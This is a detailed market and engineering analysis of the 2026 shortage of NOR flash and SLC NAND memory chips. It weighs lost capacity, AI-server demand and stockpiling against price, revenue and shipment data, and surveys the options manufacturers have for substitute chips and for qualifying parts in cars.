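TrendForce, which otherwise emphasizes lost supply, provides the best evidence that buyers' fear has worsened the shortage. It found that industrial, automotive and networking customers had begun rebuilding their SLC NAND stocks, which set off a "pronounced wave of precautionary purchasing" in the second quarter of 2026.

Stockpiling could easily have raised prices. If every SLC NAND customer bought an extra month's supply within a quarter, demand would rise by a third. If one in four did, it would rise by about 8%. Underlying demand was growing only modestly, so stockpiling may account for much of the increase in orders that quarter, though TrendForce doesn't give the quantities.

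Not all of this buying was excessive. The word "rebuilding" suggests that some customers were replacing stocks they had run down during the glut, and a carmaker that ran short of chips in 2021 may want to hold more permanently. Such buying stops once customers have the stock they want, but it doesn't leave them with a surplus to use up.

There is less evidence for NOR, because TrendForce mentions the wave of buying only for SLC NAND. NOR customers had the same motive, though, since their suppliers had put them on allocation and were taking longer to deliver. TrendForce's findings are also evidence of stockpiling rather than double ordering, which is hard to see from outside until customers cancel the surplus orders.

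Final orders for the chips that Micron and Kioxia are discontinuing have added to the stockpiling. A manufacturer that expects to build the same controller until 2030 may have ordered its entire supply at once. It won't need to buy again for some time, which could deepen a later slump in orders. But it will need a new supplier when that stock runs out, so these purchases postpone some of the demand for the remaining makers' chips rather than removing it.

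### Weaker consumer orders and the turn in NAND prices

By November 2026, parts of the memory market were weakening. Winbond's president, Pei-Ming Chen, told investors on 3 November that consumer orders had softened in the fourth quarter (廖, 2026, *華邦電第四季市場冷？ 公司解釋了*). He also said that AI demand remained strong and that memory supply could stay tight until 2028.

High memory prices are part of why consumer demand is weak, and DRAMeXchange expects it to stay weak in 2027 because more expensive devices put buyers off. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* that TrendForce also expects PC and phone makers to put less NAND in each device to avoid raising its price. PC makers can't reduce the capacity of the start-up chip in the same way, because the firmware has to fit on it, but they will need fewer of these chips if they sell fewer PCs.

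The change in mainstream NAND is clearer. In early November, suppliers said that prices could no longer rise. *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) describes this as a turning point after about 18 months of gains. Two weeks later, TechSpot published *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026). TrendForce still expected contract prices to rise by 8–13% over the fourth quarter as a whole, according to 권's article of 30 November. TrendForce forecast that prices would fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and that all NAND product groups would decline from the second quarter.

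According to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026), the main cause of the expected fall is that Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for solid-state drives by more than American ones have added. 권 attributes the cuts to a shortage of GPUs, slow progress in making money from AI, and the large stocks the Chinese companies already hold. TrendForce also expects NAND output to grow by 25–30% in 2027.

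The market turned sooner than TrendForce had predicted. In July, TrendForce wrote that memory module makers held high stocks because of weak consumer demand, but that other customers' stocks were largely under control. It expected supply to overtake demand only in the second half of 2027. Four months later, large stocks at cloud companies were helping to bring prices down. TrendForce follows the market closely and evidently missed this build-up, so customers could also be building up stocks of NOR and SLC NAND unnoticed.

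But these forecasts mainly concern the 3D NAND used in solid-state drives and phones, and 권 doesn't say whether "all product groups" includes low-capacity SLC NAND. A surplus of terabit chips would not supply router makers with the 1 Gb chips they need. It could help indirectly if eMMC became cheaper and some manufacturers redesigned their products to use it. Cheaper eMMC would also give Macronix less reason to take capacity from NOR. Both effects would take time, and the low-capacity eMMC that Macronix sells may not fall in price along with mainstream NAND, because Macronix makes it from scarce MLC.

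The slowdown in consumer electronics also has a limited effect. Consumer products account for only a small part of Macronix's NOR revenue, though its much larger computer category may include PCs. The effect should be greatest on the low-density NOR chips in cheap appliances. TrendForce already expected low-density NOR prices to level off in some segments as Chinese suppliers add capacity.

DRAM makes up most of the memory market, and its prices could turn later. Morales (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to stabilize in 2027 and drop in 2028.

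### Macronix's share price

Macronix's shares fell 48%, from NT$192 on 22 June to NT$99.5 on 22 October. Yet 黃 reports that the company's third-quarter revenue rose 27% from the previous quarter to a record. Investors buy shares for future profits, so memory shares often fall while earnings are still rising. The drop could mean that investors expected the shortage to end.

The stockbroker whose report 黃 describes instead cut its target price for Macronix shares from NT$218 to NT$155 because the company had limited capacity, too little inventory to sell and a disappointing yield of working eMMC chips. These problems held back shipments and do not indicate weak demand. The broker still advised investors to increase their holdings, according to 三立新聞網's *目標價155元！法人喊「這記憶體大廠」增加持股 關鍵原因曝光* (2026). It expected selling prices to keep rising, and its new target was still more than 50% above the share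 price on 22 October.

Macronix's low inventory is weaker evidence against a coming glut than it may seem. Customers build up their own supplies of chips during a shortage, so a maker's warehouse can be nearly empty just before orders collapse.

Other memory shares also fell in the second half of the year. Lee reports that shares in Samsung and SK Hynix lost about a third of their value in the three months to 20 November, amid fears that the boom was near its peak. Some of the fall in Macronix's shares probably reflects the same worry about memory and AI spending, so the fall adds little to the evidence from NAND prices, and even less about NOR in particular.

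### Why TrendForce and the makers expect prices to hold

TrendForce's main reply is that suppliers have permanently left the market. Samsung has removed the NAND equipment from Line 12, and it won't return even if stockpiling ends. TrendForce also points to steady demand from industrial and automotive customers.

Permanent closures make a full return to old prices less likely, especially for SLC NAND, which is losing output from several makers at once. But suppliers were also leaving NOR in 2017, and prices still fell after the remaining makers expanded. In June 2026 TrendForce saw no significant expansion plans, so a similar fall depends on how much capacity makers add later.

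The argument that demand is steady is a less convincing reply, because it is about how many chips customers use rather than how many they buy. TrendForce found that industrial and automotive companies were among the customers stockpiling in the second quarter. They could keep building cars and controllers at the same rate and still cut their orders sharply while using up their stocks. Industrial customers did much the same after the last shortage.

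Other people in the industry expect a long shortage of memory in general. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and sees little chance of balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Like Winbond, Team Group benefits when customers believe such forecasts and buy early. In Evertiq's *It's gotten worse* (2026), Nikolaos Florous, who spoke about the memory market at Evertiq's trade fairs, argues, contrary to Handy, that the wave of AI investment is much stronger than memory's usual cycle.

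Aasholm estimates that nearly half of memory capacity is under long-term contracts with fixed commitments, and concludes that a repeat of the 2022–23 crash is "not plausible". He still expects prices to fall over time as AI spending cools. Florous says smaller buyers are also moving from the spot market to agreements of six months to two years. TrendForce expects NOR and SLC NAND makers to rely more on such agreements and to accept orders selectively. The agreements could reduce double ordering, since buyers are less likely to order twice what they need if they have to pay for all of it.

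However, a company that signs a contract during a shortage may commit to buying more chips than it needs. After the last shortage, some chip designers paid penalties to get out of agreements with foundries. If buyers of NOR and SLC NAND honor their contracts instead, they will keep taking deliveries after they have enough chips, and the surplus will build up in their warehouses before it reduces the makers' sales.

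## Whether supply fell or demand rose: what prices and shipments show

Prices would rise under all three accounts of the shortage, so the 2026 price rises alone can't show which is right. The accounts differ more on how many chips manufacturers shipped and how many they and their customers kept in stock.

| | Lost factory capacity | AI equipment's own demand | Stockpiling and the price cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
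| Prices | Rise wherever makers cut output | Rise most for high-density NOR | Rise for most chips, then fall quickly |
| World shipments | Fall | Hold steady or rise | Hold steady or rise, then fall |
| Makers' stocks | Fall | Fall | Fall, then build up |
| Customers' stocks | Fall | Fall or stay low | Rise |

Comparing prices with shipments works best while makers have spare capacity, because they can then meet extra demand by shipping more. Once their factories are full, extra demand raises prices but not shipments. AI demand and stockpiling then look the same to makers, and telling them apart requires data on customers' inventories.

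Macronix still had spare capacity in October 2025. Taipei Times reports that its chairman, Miin-Chyou Wu, promised investors he would reduce idle capacity and work through excess inventory. By January 2026 its factories were running at close to full capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Macronix restarts NT$22B capex to boost MLC eMMC and NOR flash output*. Because Macronix was filling idle lines, its total output was probably growing when prices began to climb. That suggests demand started the price rise, though some of the new orders were for MLC NAND, and some buyers were probably reacting to Samsung's planned withdrawal.

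### Prices from late 2025 to November 2026

In November 2025 Macronix was preparing to raise its NOR prices by 30% for the first quarter of 2026, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge* (2025). Wu was already pointing to the growing use of NOR in servers and data centres.

TrendForce's figures for the first half of 2026 are the closest thing to a price record for the two chips. TrendForce put the price increases at 100–120% for NOR and 130–150% for SLC NAND, but these are partly estimates because it published them on 16 June, two weeks before the half ended. If Macronix raised its prices by 30% in the first quarter as planned and other makers did much the same, NOR prices must have risen another 54–69% in the second quarter to reach TrendForce's total. TrendForce also observed a wave of precautionary buying of SLC NAND that quarter.

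TrendForce's figures for the second half are forecasts, and it raised them sharply. Its SLC NAND forecast went from 70–75% in June to 120–170% four weeks later. In June it described demand growth for most SLC NAND products as modest, but in July it said demand was accelerating in all four main groups of uses and that MLC buyers were switching to SLC. Underlying demand can hardly have changed that much in four weeks, so the switch from MLC is the more plausible reason for the revision, though the size of the revision also shows how uncertain these forecasts are.

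Giantec, a Chinese NOR supplier, told distributors that all its NOR would cost 25% more from 6 July, according to DIGITIMES's *Chinese NOR Flash supplier Giantec raises prices 25%* (2026). The increase also applied to orders already placed but not yet delivered. A supplier would be unlikely to try this if its customers could easily buy elsewhere.

| Published | Chip | Price rise | Period | Kind of figure |
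|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Macronix's NOR | 30% | First quarter of 2026 | Reported plan |
| June 2026 | All NOR | 100–120% | First half | Estimate |
| June 2026 | SLC NAND | 130–150% | First half | Estimate |
| June 2026 | High-density NOR | 60–65% or more | Second half | Forecast |
| June 2026 | SLC NAND | 70–75% | Second half | Forecast |
| July 2026 | Giantec's NOR | 25% | From 6 July | Announced rise |
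| July 2026 | SLC NAND | 120–170% | Second half compared with first | Forecast |
| September 2026 | NOR of 256 Mb and above | 90–110% | Second half | Forecast |
| September 2026 | NOR of 128 Mb and below | 10–20% | Fourth quarter | Forecast |

The most recent recorded prices are for flash other than NOR and SLC NAND. The contract price of general-purpose NAND for memory cards and USB drives fell 8% in November to $28.20, its first fall in 23 months, according to DRAMeXchange data in 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). DRAMeXchange has long used a 128 Gb MLC chip as its benchmark for this category. If it still does, the price that fell was for MLC NAND.

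이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) attributes the fall to customers who switched to other kinds of NAND because the price had risen so much and they couldn't get enough chips. They had a strong incentive to switch, since 권 reports a late November spot price of $13.79 for a 512 Gb NAND chip, which is about an eighth as much per gigabit as a 128 Gb chip at $28.20. A price drop caused by buyers switching to other chips doesn't show that supply has recovered, and some of those buyers may have moved to SLC NAND.

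### Why the half-year figures don't simply multiply

At the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges, SLC NAND prices rise 140% in the first half of 2026 and, in the July forecast, 145% in the second. If the second rise starts from the price at which the first ended, prices at the end of 2026 would be 5.9 times their starting level (2.40 × 2.45). The June figures are cumulative rises, but the July forecast compares the second half with the first and may compare their average prices. In that case, the second rise starts from the first half's average, which is well below the price at the end of that half because prices rose throughout it.

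The table shows two ways the same forecast could come true. It sets the price in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 100 and assumes an even rate of increase in the first half. In both columns, the second-half average is 145% above the first-half average.

| Quarter | Price jumps in the third quarter, then holds | Price keeps rising at an even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 2026 | 155 | 155 |
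| Q2 2026 | 240 | 240 |
| Q3 2026 | 484 | 377 |
| Q4 2026 | 484 | 591 |

Prices end the year at 4.8 times their starting level in one case and 5.9 times in the other. The 5.9 figure matches the simple multiplication only by coincidence. Even allowing for the uncertainty about the base, TrendForce raised its forecast substantially. If prices rose at a steady rate, June's forecast of 70–75% would put the second-half average 83–87% above the first-half average, far below July's forecast of 120–170%.

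The 100–120% rise in NOR prices in the first half is an average for all NOR, while the 90–110% rise forecast for the second half covers only chips of 256 Mb and above. Compounding the midpoints gives 4.2 times the starting price. That is probably too low for high-density chips, because TrendForce says they rose by more than the average in the first half. It is too high for lower-density chips.

TrendForce expects NAND prices to fall from quarter to quarter in 2027, while 东方财富网 reports that Goldman Sachs expects Samsung's and SK Hynix's average NAND prices that year to be 22% and 20% higher than in 2026. Both forecasts could be right, because low prices in early 2026 pull down the 2026 average.

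Han (2026), in *Niche demand drives SLC NAND prices up nearly tenfold*, published on 21 July, reports a much larger rise for SLC NAND. TrendForce estimates that the average contract price had reached 2.3–2.5 times its starting level by the end of June, so it would have had to quadruple in three weeks to reach ten times the starting level. Han is therefore probably measuring from the low point of the slump or citing spot prices for particular chips.

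Macronix's results provide a rough check on how much prices rose. 黃 reports that its revenue from NAND other than eMMC, probably mostly SLC, was about five times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. If the price of this NAND had risen tenfold, Macronix would have sold about half as much of it. That is possible, since Macronix was moving NAND capacity to MLC, but a smaller price rise is more likely.

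### High-density and low-density NOR

By September, TrendForce expected very different price rises for large and small NOR chips. It forecast a 90–110% rise for chips of 256 Mb and above, citing strong demand from AI servers and cars and the limited ability of Taiwanese makers, the main suppliers of these chips, to increase output. For chips of 128 Mb and below, price rises in consumer products were slowing as Chinese makers added capacity.

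Low-density chips were still expensive, even though their prices rose more slowly. At 10–20% a quarter, prices would rise 46–107% over a year. If Giantec's 25% increase was typical of the third quarter, low-density prices would rise about 38–50% over the second half, roughly half the rate TrendForce expected for high-density chips.

AI demand would produce this difference, because AI servers use few of the smallest chips, but lost capacity would produce it too. TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge* gives 512 Mb as Macronix's mainstream NOR density, so most of the production Macronix gave up was probably in high-density chips. Stockpiling alone explains the difference less well, since buyers can store small, cheap chips at least as easily as large ones. But weak sales of consumer electronics may have hidden some stockpiling of small chips.

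The September forecast is also getting old. 证券时报 reported it on 14 September in *集邦咨询：下半年NOR Flash价格走势分化 高容量产品涨幅预估达90%—110%*, about seven weeks before NAND suppliers said their prices could rise no further. According to 黃 (2026), in *華邦電 Q3 EPS 衝7.58元、再砸731億擴廠 法說4重點一次看*, Winbond's president told investors on 3 November that he still saw room for high-density NOR prices to rise, but he gave no figure.

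### Macronix's third quarter

Macronix's NOR revenue rose 21% from the second quarter to the third, while its index of shipped density fell by about 12%, 黃 reports. Revenue equals the number of bits sold multiplied by the average price per bit, so the average price per bit rose by about 37.5% (1.21 ÷ 0.88 = 1.375), or between 36% and 39% allowing for rounding in the two figures.

The calculation assumes that the index measures the total number of bits shipped. "Shipment density" could also mean the average capacity of each chip, but that is unlikely because data-centre customers were moving to higher-capacity chips, which would have raised the average. Wu's explanation also fits total bits better, because moving production capacity to NAND would reduce the total without necessarily reducing the capacity of each chip.

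Revenue per bit can also change when customers buy a different mix of chips, even if no price changes. Industrial, medical and aerospace customers tend to pay more per bit because their chips must tolerate more heat and last longer. Macronix's revenue from these customers rose 48% in the quarter, and their share of its NOR revenue rose from 13% to 16%. Even if they paid twice as much per bit as everyone else, the underlying price rise would still be about 35%, so this shift accounts for very little of the increase.

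The move to larger chips has the opposite effect. A large chip usually costs less per bit because it spreads the cost of packaging, testing and supporting circuits over more bits. If high-density bits cost half as much as low-density ones, and their share of shipments rose from 60% to 70%, a true price rise of 48% would show up as only 37.5%. Macronix doesn't publish the split, so the true figure could plausibly be from the mid-thirties to the high forties.

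On these figures, high-density prices would have to rise another 38–53% in the fourth quarter, with no slowdown in the rate of increase, to meet TrendForce's September forecast.

Prices and shipments of mainstream NAND both rose, which points to rising demand. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that the industry's NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter while bit shipments rose 6%, which implies a price rise of about 16%. Macronix's NOR prices rose more than twice as fast while shipments fell, which points to lower supply, at least from Macronix.

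But Macronix's shipments seem to have fallen only after most of the price rise. By 黃's figures, its NOR revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.1 times that of the third quarter of 2025. TrendForce estimates that the average NOR price in the second quarter was 2.0–2.2 times its late-2025 level. If Macronix's prices followed that average, it was shipping about as many NOR bits as in the slump, give or take 6%. Its shipments may have been somewhat lower, because it sells many of the high-density chips whose prices rose fastest. Even so, most of the drop in Macronix's supply probably reached customers in the third quarter, too late to explain why NOR prices doubled in the first half.

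The delay makes sense because Macronix takes five or six months to make a chip, so a cut in wafer starts in January would have reduced deliveries in June or July. Buyers who expected this could have stockpiled chips and pushed prices up earlier. In that case, both accounts would be partly right, since demand would have risen in response to the lost supply.

### Output at Winbond and GigaDevice

Customers who couldn't get NOR from Macronix may have found it at Winbond. In September, TrendForce expected Winbond's NOR bit output to grow the most of the three leading makers in 2026, 蘇 reported. Winbond was processing only slightly more wafers but getting many more bits from each, mainly because its 45-nanometre NOR process, the successor to its 58-nanometre one, had reached full production. If everything on the chip shrank in proportion, each wafer would hold about 66% more bits, so moving half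 the wafers to the new process would raise output by a third.

TrendForce also credits Winbond's move to 25 and 20 nanometres. Those are probably DRAM processes, since 黃 mentions 20-nanometre products in Winbond's DRAM business and makers have only recently reached 45 nanometres with NOR. A finer DRAM process could still free wafers for NOR.

GigaDevice's output, however, fell in the first half of the year, when prices were rising fastest, because the company was changing foundries. TrendForce expected output to recover gradually in the second half. GigaDevice was also moving its chips of 32 Mb and above to finer processes. The lost output had no obvious connection to AI memory.

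TrendForce expected NOR bits at Macronix to grow much more slowly than the company's total capacity in 2026.

The three makers' shares of 2024 sales give a rough estimate of how NOR supply changed in the third quarter. Macronix had 17.3% of the market, so a 12% fall in its shipments would remove about 2.1% of the world's supply. Winbond, with 27.4%, could make up for that by shipping 7.6% more bits than in the previous quarter. It was aiming for 30–40% more NOR capacity in a year, or about 7–9% a quarter, so if it was on schedule it would have roughly offset Macronix's fall. GigaDevice was also recovering, so total NOR supply probably held steady or grew slightly.

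That makes lost capacity an incomplete explanation for the NOR shortage, but the amounts are small enough to leave considerable doubt. If, as before, doubling the price cuts orders by only 5%, a 37.5% price rise requires demand to outgrow supply by only about 2.4%. Macronix's withdrawal could have caused nearly all of that gap if Winbond had fallen behind schedule. So could a small increase in orders from data centres, or some customers adding a few days' worth of chips to their stocks.

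### Revenue, margins and stocks

Macronix reported a gross margin of 70.5% for the third quarter, and Winbond reported 70.6%. Winbond's figure includes a business outside memory, and its memory business alone had a gross margin of about 74%. In the table, cost of sales is revenue minus gross profit.

| | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Cost of sales (NT$ billion) | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
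| Macronix, Q3 2025 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 13.5% | −13.9% |
| Macronix, Q2 2026 | 19.1 | 6.8 | 64.4% | 46.9% |
| Macronix, Q3 2026 | 24.2 | 7.2 | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| Winbond's memory business, Q3 2026 | 74.3 | 19.4 | 73.9% | 59.8% |

High margins are consistent with all three accounts, since a maker can charge more whether supply has fallen or demand has risen. Macronix's costs are more informative. Its revenue nearly tripled in a year, but its cost of sales rose by less than 1%, from NT$7.10 billion (according to StorageNewsletter) to NT$7.15 billion. The company therefore seems to have sold a similar amount of silicon at nearly three times the price.

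The comparison is inexact. Macronix's 2025 costs included idle factory lines, so it may have sold more silicon in 2026 for the same cost. Old stock also affects the figures. When chip prices slump, accounting rules require a company to value unsold chips at what they could sell for and book the loss as a cost. When prices recover, the company can reverse that entry, which lowers its costs and raises its margin. Wu said these reversals came mainly from NOR and would continue in 2027 on a limited scale. Macronix was therefore still benefiting from chips it had made in the slump, and it may have shipped more chips in early 2026 than it made.

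黃's growth rates imply that the cost of sales in Winbond's memory business rose by about 25% from the second quarter to the third, which suggests that Winbond shipped more chips or more expensive ones. DRAM may account for most of that increase. DRAM revenue rose 50% in the quarter and flash revenue about 34%. Since the memory business as a whole grew 43.7%, flash must have made up a little over a third of its third-quarter revenue. The 34% combines changes in price and volume for both NOR and SLC NAND. If Winbond shipped 8% more flash bits, its average flash price rose by about 24%.

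Macronix's inventories grew by about 18% in the third quarter despite the shortage, to NT$11.5 billion, or about 148 days of sales at cost, compared with 130 days a quarter earlier. Wu said that Macronix still had to configure some of this stock to customers' orders before shipping it. Macronix also always holds many unfinished wafers because its chips take so long to make, and the new eMMC products probably added to them. The increase is therefore only weak evidence that customers had started to buy less. It would be stronger evidence if inventories kept rising after eMMC production had stabilized.

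### Data that would settle the question

For NOR, the most useful figure would be the total bits shipped each quarter by all makers, broken down by density. If shipments fell between late 2025 and mid-2026, that would support the lost-capacity account. A rise, which seems more likely from the revenue and cost figures, would mean that demand had outgrown a larger supply. The data would have to be accurate to within a percentage point or two, because gaps that small between supply and demand can move the price a lot. Shipment figures from Winbond and GigaDevice, combined with Macronix's index, would cover nearly two-thirds of the market.

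Analysts couldn't distinguish AI demand from stockpiling using shipments alone. They would also need to know how many months' supply of NOR and SLC NAND was held by car-parts makers, industrial companies and distributors. Companies publish the total value of their inventories, but a few dollars' worth of flash is too small to detect in a total that includes motors, screens and processors. Macronix could help by reporting data centres separately from PCs in its computer category, and AI servers separately from ordinary ones.

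The case for lost supply is stronger for SLC NAND, because several makers were reducing output or preparing to leave the market while MLC buyers were switching to SLC, but the figures are less complete. Macronix's revenue from NAND other than eMMC rose 55% in the third quarter, and Wu said SLC NAND was still in short supply, but the company gave no matching figure for bits shipped. Kioxia and Micron had well over half the market in 2024, so their SLC NAND shipments would be the best evidence of whether supply fell. Shipments in the second half of 2026 could be misleading, however, because customers were placing last orders for discontinued chips, and both companies could have shipped more SLC NAND just before supplying less.

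## Which manufacturers can switch chips, and which must pay or wait

The "severe undersupply" that Stokel-Walker reported in September could force manufacturers to pay more for NOR flash and SLC NAND, or to stop building when they run out. Some of both is hard to avoid. If chipmakers produce 95 chips for every 100 that manufacturers want to install, five products go unbuilt at any price, unless somebody uses up old stock or redesigns a product to do without the chip. Higher prices mainly affect which products go unbuilt.

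Sources disagree about how many manufacturers can switch chips. TrendForce's *Mature Memory Structural Shortage* (2026) calls cars and edge AI "highly unsubstitutable" markets. But Evertiq's *Memory shortage pushes engineers to design around availability* (2026) reports a survey of more than 100 engineers in which 39% had qualified another memory supplier and 36% had redesigned products around memory they could reliably get. The survey covered all kinds of memory, not just NOR flash and SLC NAND. Both sources could be right, because switching can mean anything from changing a few lines of firmware to designing a new product.

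The times in this table are rough estimates for ordinary commercial products, counted from when the manufacturer has samples. Cars and medical devices take longer.

| Way out | Changes to the board | Changes to the firmware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible NOR from another maker | None if package and voltage match | Chip identification and settings | 1–3 months |
| NOR of a different density | Often none | Memory layout, sometimes longer addresses | 1–4 months |
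| SLC NAND | Small or large | New driver, error correction, bad-block handling, new start-up sequence | 4–9 months |
| eMMC | New layout | New driver and start-up sequence | 6–12 months |
| Microcontroller with built-in flash | New board | Whole program moved to a new processor | 9–18 months |
| MRAM | Small if a suitable part exists | Usually small | 3–9 months |

### A compatible chip from another maker

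Serial NOR chips in the common eight-pin package have the same pin layout and basic commands whoever makes them, so a board designed for a Winbond chip can often use one from Macronix or GigaDevice if the voltage, package size, speed and temperature range match.

Firmware causes more trouble. Every chip returns a code for its maker and capacity, and start-up software that checks this code against a list of known chips may stop if it finds no match. Software also has to set a bit to read over four data lines instead of one, and Macronix puts that bit in the chip's first status register, while Winbond puts it in the second. On many Winbond chips, the bit in Macronix's position helps select which blocks are write-protected, so software written for a Macronix chip could lock the wrong part of a Winbond one.

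After fixing this, engineers restart the device thousands of times, cut the power during updates, and run it at its temperature and voltage limits. The work isn't difficult, but a company with dozens of products has to repeat it for each one.

Some advertised replacements fit fewer boards than they seem to. *W25Q512JV Alternative* (Lee, 2026) presents a 512 Mb Micron chip as an exact substitute for a widely used Winbond one. Lee writes for a company that sells the Micron part. The Micron chip fits boards laid out for the 24-ball version of the Winbond chip, but not boards laid out for the 8- and 16-contact versions that Winbond also sells.

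Manufacturers have even fewer options for the fast type of NOR with eight data lines. In August, a developer asked on STMicroelectronics' user forum for a 512 Mb chip to use with the STM32N6, a microcontroller without built-in flash (El_Chez, 2026, *Unavailablity of NOR Flash*). The two recommended Macronix chips and the others on STMicroelectronics' list were out of stock everywhere.

Another user suggested four alternatives. GigaDevice's GD25LX256E has half the required capacity. Infineon's S28HL512T runs at about 3 volts, while the recommended Macronix chips run at 1.8 volts. The Winbond suggestion included the W35N series, which is NAND. Micron's MT35XU512 was the only close match. El_Chez was still designing the product and could choose a board to suit another chip. That would be more expensive for a company already in production.

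Finding a second supplier helps a manufacturer but doesn't increase the total supply of chips. TrendForce expected price rises by foreign chipmakers to push Chinese customers to local suppliers such as Puya. Customers who switched would compete with Puya's existing customers and leave a few more chips for the foreign chipmakers' other buyers.

### A different density

Using a smaller chip eases the shortage, because a 128 Mb chip takes up roughly half the silicon of a 256 Mb one. It also saves money, since in September TrendForce forecast much slower price rises for chips of 128 Mb and below than for larger ones.

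The boundary between the two groups is also technical. Traditional serial NOR commands use a three-byte address, which can select 2²⁴ bytes, or 16 megabytes (128 Mb). Larger chips need four-byte addresses or a command that switches between sections of the chip. Four-byte addressing can cause a well-known fault when a device restarts without resetting its flash. The program built into the processor sends three-byte addresses while the chip is still set to receive four, and the device hangs until someone unplugs it.

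Switching to a smaller 128 Mb chip avoids that problem but requires smaller firmware. Engineers can compress the firmware, or drop features, as motherboard makers did when their BIOS chips filled up. If the device keeps a backup copy of its firmware, removing that copy nearly halves the space needed, but more devices may stop working in customers' homes.

Switching to a higher-capacity chip is easier for the software, but those chips are the scarcest. Han, in *AI upgrades intensify high-capacity NOR Flash shortages*, expected the severe shortages to be in high-capacity chips. Puya, however, told investors that its NOR chips of different densities share production capacity and that price rises had begun with large chips and spread to medium and small ones, according to GMT8 Press' *Puran Group* (2026), which translates the company's name differently.

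### SLC NAND or eMMC in place of NOR

Some serial SLC NAND chips come in the same eight-contact package as larger NOR chips and use the same signals, so the board may need little change. But the software has to change to read whole pages. The processor's built-in start-up program must also be able to read whole pages, and the manufacturer can't add this ability later because the program is fixed in the processor's silicon.

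The firmware has to use the exact error-correction scheme that the start-up program supports, unless the chip corrects its own errors, as the Winbond chip in the Asus router does. The firmware also has to manage bad blocks, and up to 20 of the 1,024 blocks in Winbond's chip may already be bad when it leaves the factory. The machine that loads software into new chips also needs a different procedure, because the bad blocks it must skip vary from chip to chip.

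Switching is harder for a device that runs its program directly from NOR, because the program would first have to be copied into memory. If the program takes up 16 megabytes and the processor has one megabyte of internal memory, the designer must add a DRAM chip to hold the copy, and DRAM is scarce too.

Switching to SLC NAND is also a poor way to avoid high prices, since TrendForce expected its price to rise even faster than NOR's. A stockbroker's report on GigaDevice, *利基存储全面涨价，AI 推动定制化需求增长* (2026), describes many larger-capacity designs moving to 2D NAND and a very large shortage there.

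eMMC takes error correction and bad-block handling off the firmware, but it needs a new board layout and a processor with an eMMC interface. A 4-gigabyte part, small by eMMC standards, holds 128 times as much as a 256 Mb NOR chip, so most of it would sit empty. Low-density eMMC was also among the products that the engineers in Evertiq's report expected to have trouble buying.

### Built-in flash and newer memories

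A small product may not need a separate flash chip if its designer picks a microcontroller with enough flash built in. To switch, the manufacturer must design a new board and move the whole program to a different processor. If the product has a radio, the manufacturer will usually have to repeat the radio approval tests too. General-purpose microcontrollers rarely have more than a few megabytes of flash, so this option suits thermostats better than routers.

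Microcontrollers were also hard to get in 2026. *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity* (Liu, 2026) cites a distributor who said in July that STMicroelectronics microcontrollers took 52 weeks to arrive. TrendForce (2026) reported in January that Cmsemicon, a Chinese maker, had raised the prices of its microcontrollers and NOR flash together, by 15–50%. The NOR shortage also affects microcontrollers that have a NOR chip inside the package.

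MRAM stores each bit as a direction of magnetization instead of an electric charge. It can change single bytes without erasing a block and barely wears out. Some MRAM chips use nearly the same interface as serial NOR, so the firmware changes can be small. But separate MRAM chips generally hold 128 Mb or less and cost many times as much per bit, and strong magnets can corrupt them. They make sense for an aircraft recorder or a factory controller that constantly saves its state, but not for a cheap router. MRAM may matter more inside processors, where it can replace flash at sizes below 28 nanometres. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, announced a 16-nanometre car processor with MRAM in 2025. It can be used in future cars but won't help with models already in production.

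### Qualifying a chip for a car

Before a carmaker can use a compatible chip that a router maker would accept, the chip has to pass tests on its own, then in the electronic unit that contains it, and then in the car. The durations here are typical, but practice varies between companies.

| Stage | Who does it | What happens | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip qualification | Chipmaker | Heat, humidity, temperature cycling, wear and data retention tests | 4–6 months |
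| Design-in | Supplier of the electronic unit | Engineers change the firmware and board and repeat the safety analysis | 2–6 months |
| Unit validation | Supplier of the electronic unit | Tests for vibration, heat, cold and electrical interference | 3–6 months |
| Production approval | Supplier and carmaker | The supplier submits process documents and parts from a trial run | 1–3 months |
| Vehicle approval | Carmaker | Engineers test the unit and its software in complete cars | 3–12 months |

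These stages would take 13 to 33 months if done one after another. Companies can save up to six months by choosing a chip that has already passed the first stage, and they can overlap some of the other stages. A close replacement for an existing part may not need most of the vehicle tests.

The industry standard for the first stage is AEC-Q100. In one of its main tests, the chipmaker runs 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at their maximum operating temperature. The chips pass only if none of the 231 fails. If 1% of chips would fail this test, the chance of no failures among 231 would be 0.99²³¹, or about 10%, so a pass gives 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

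Testing flash for wear is slow. At a quarter of a second per block, erasing a whole 256 Mb NOR chip takes 128 seconds, so erasing it 100,000 times would take 148 days, not counting the programming in between. Chipmakers therefore usually erase and reprogram only part of the chip for the full rated number of cycles. They then bake the chip to speed up the loss of charge and check that the data survives.

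Chips in safety-critical car systems must meet further requirements. Electronic Design's *NOR Flash Handles Secure, ASIL D Automotive Apps* (2026) describes Macronix NOR flash for systems at ASIL D, the strictest of the car industry's four safety levels, which covers functions such as steering and braking. The maker of a substitute would have to supply the same evidence of how its chip detects and reports faults.

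Because of these barriers, Infineon, itself a NOR maker, expects industrial and car companies to be hit last and hardest. PC and consumer companies met tighter supply first, but they can change parts sooner. Approval also slows new supply. 蘇, citing TrendForce's research, reports that customers have to validate new NOR output and design it into their products before using it.

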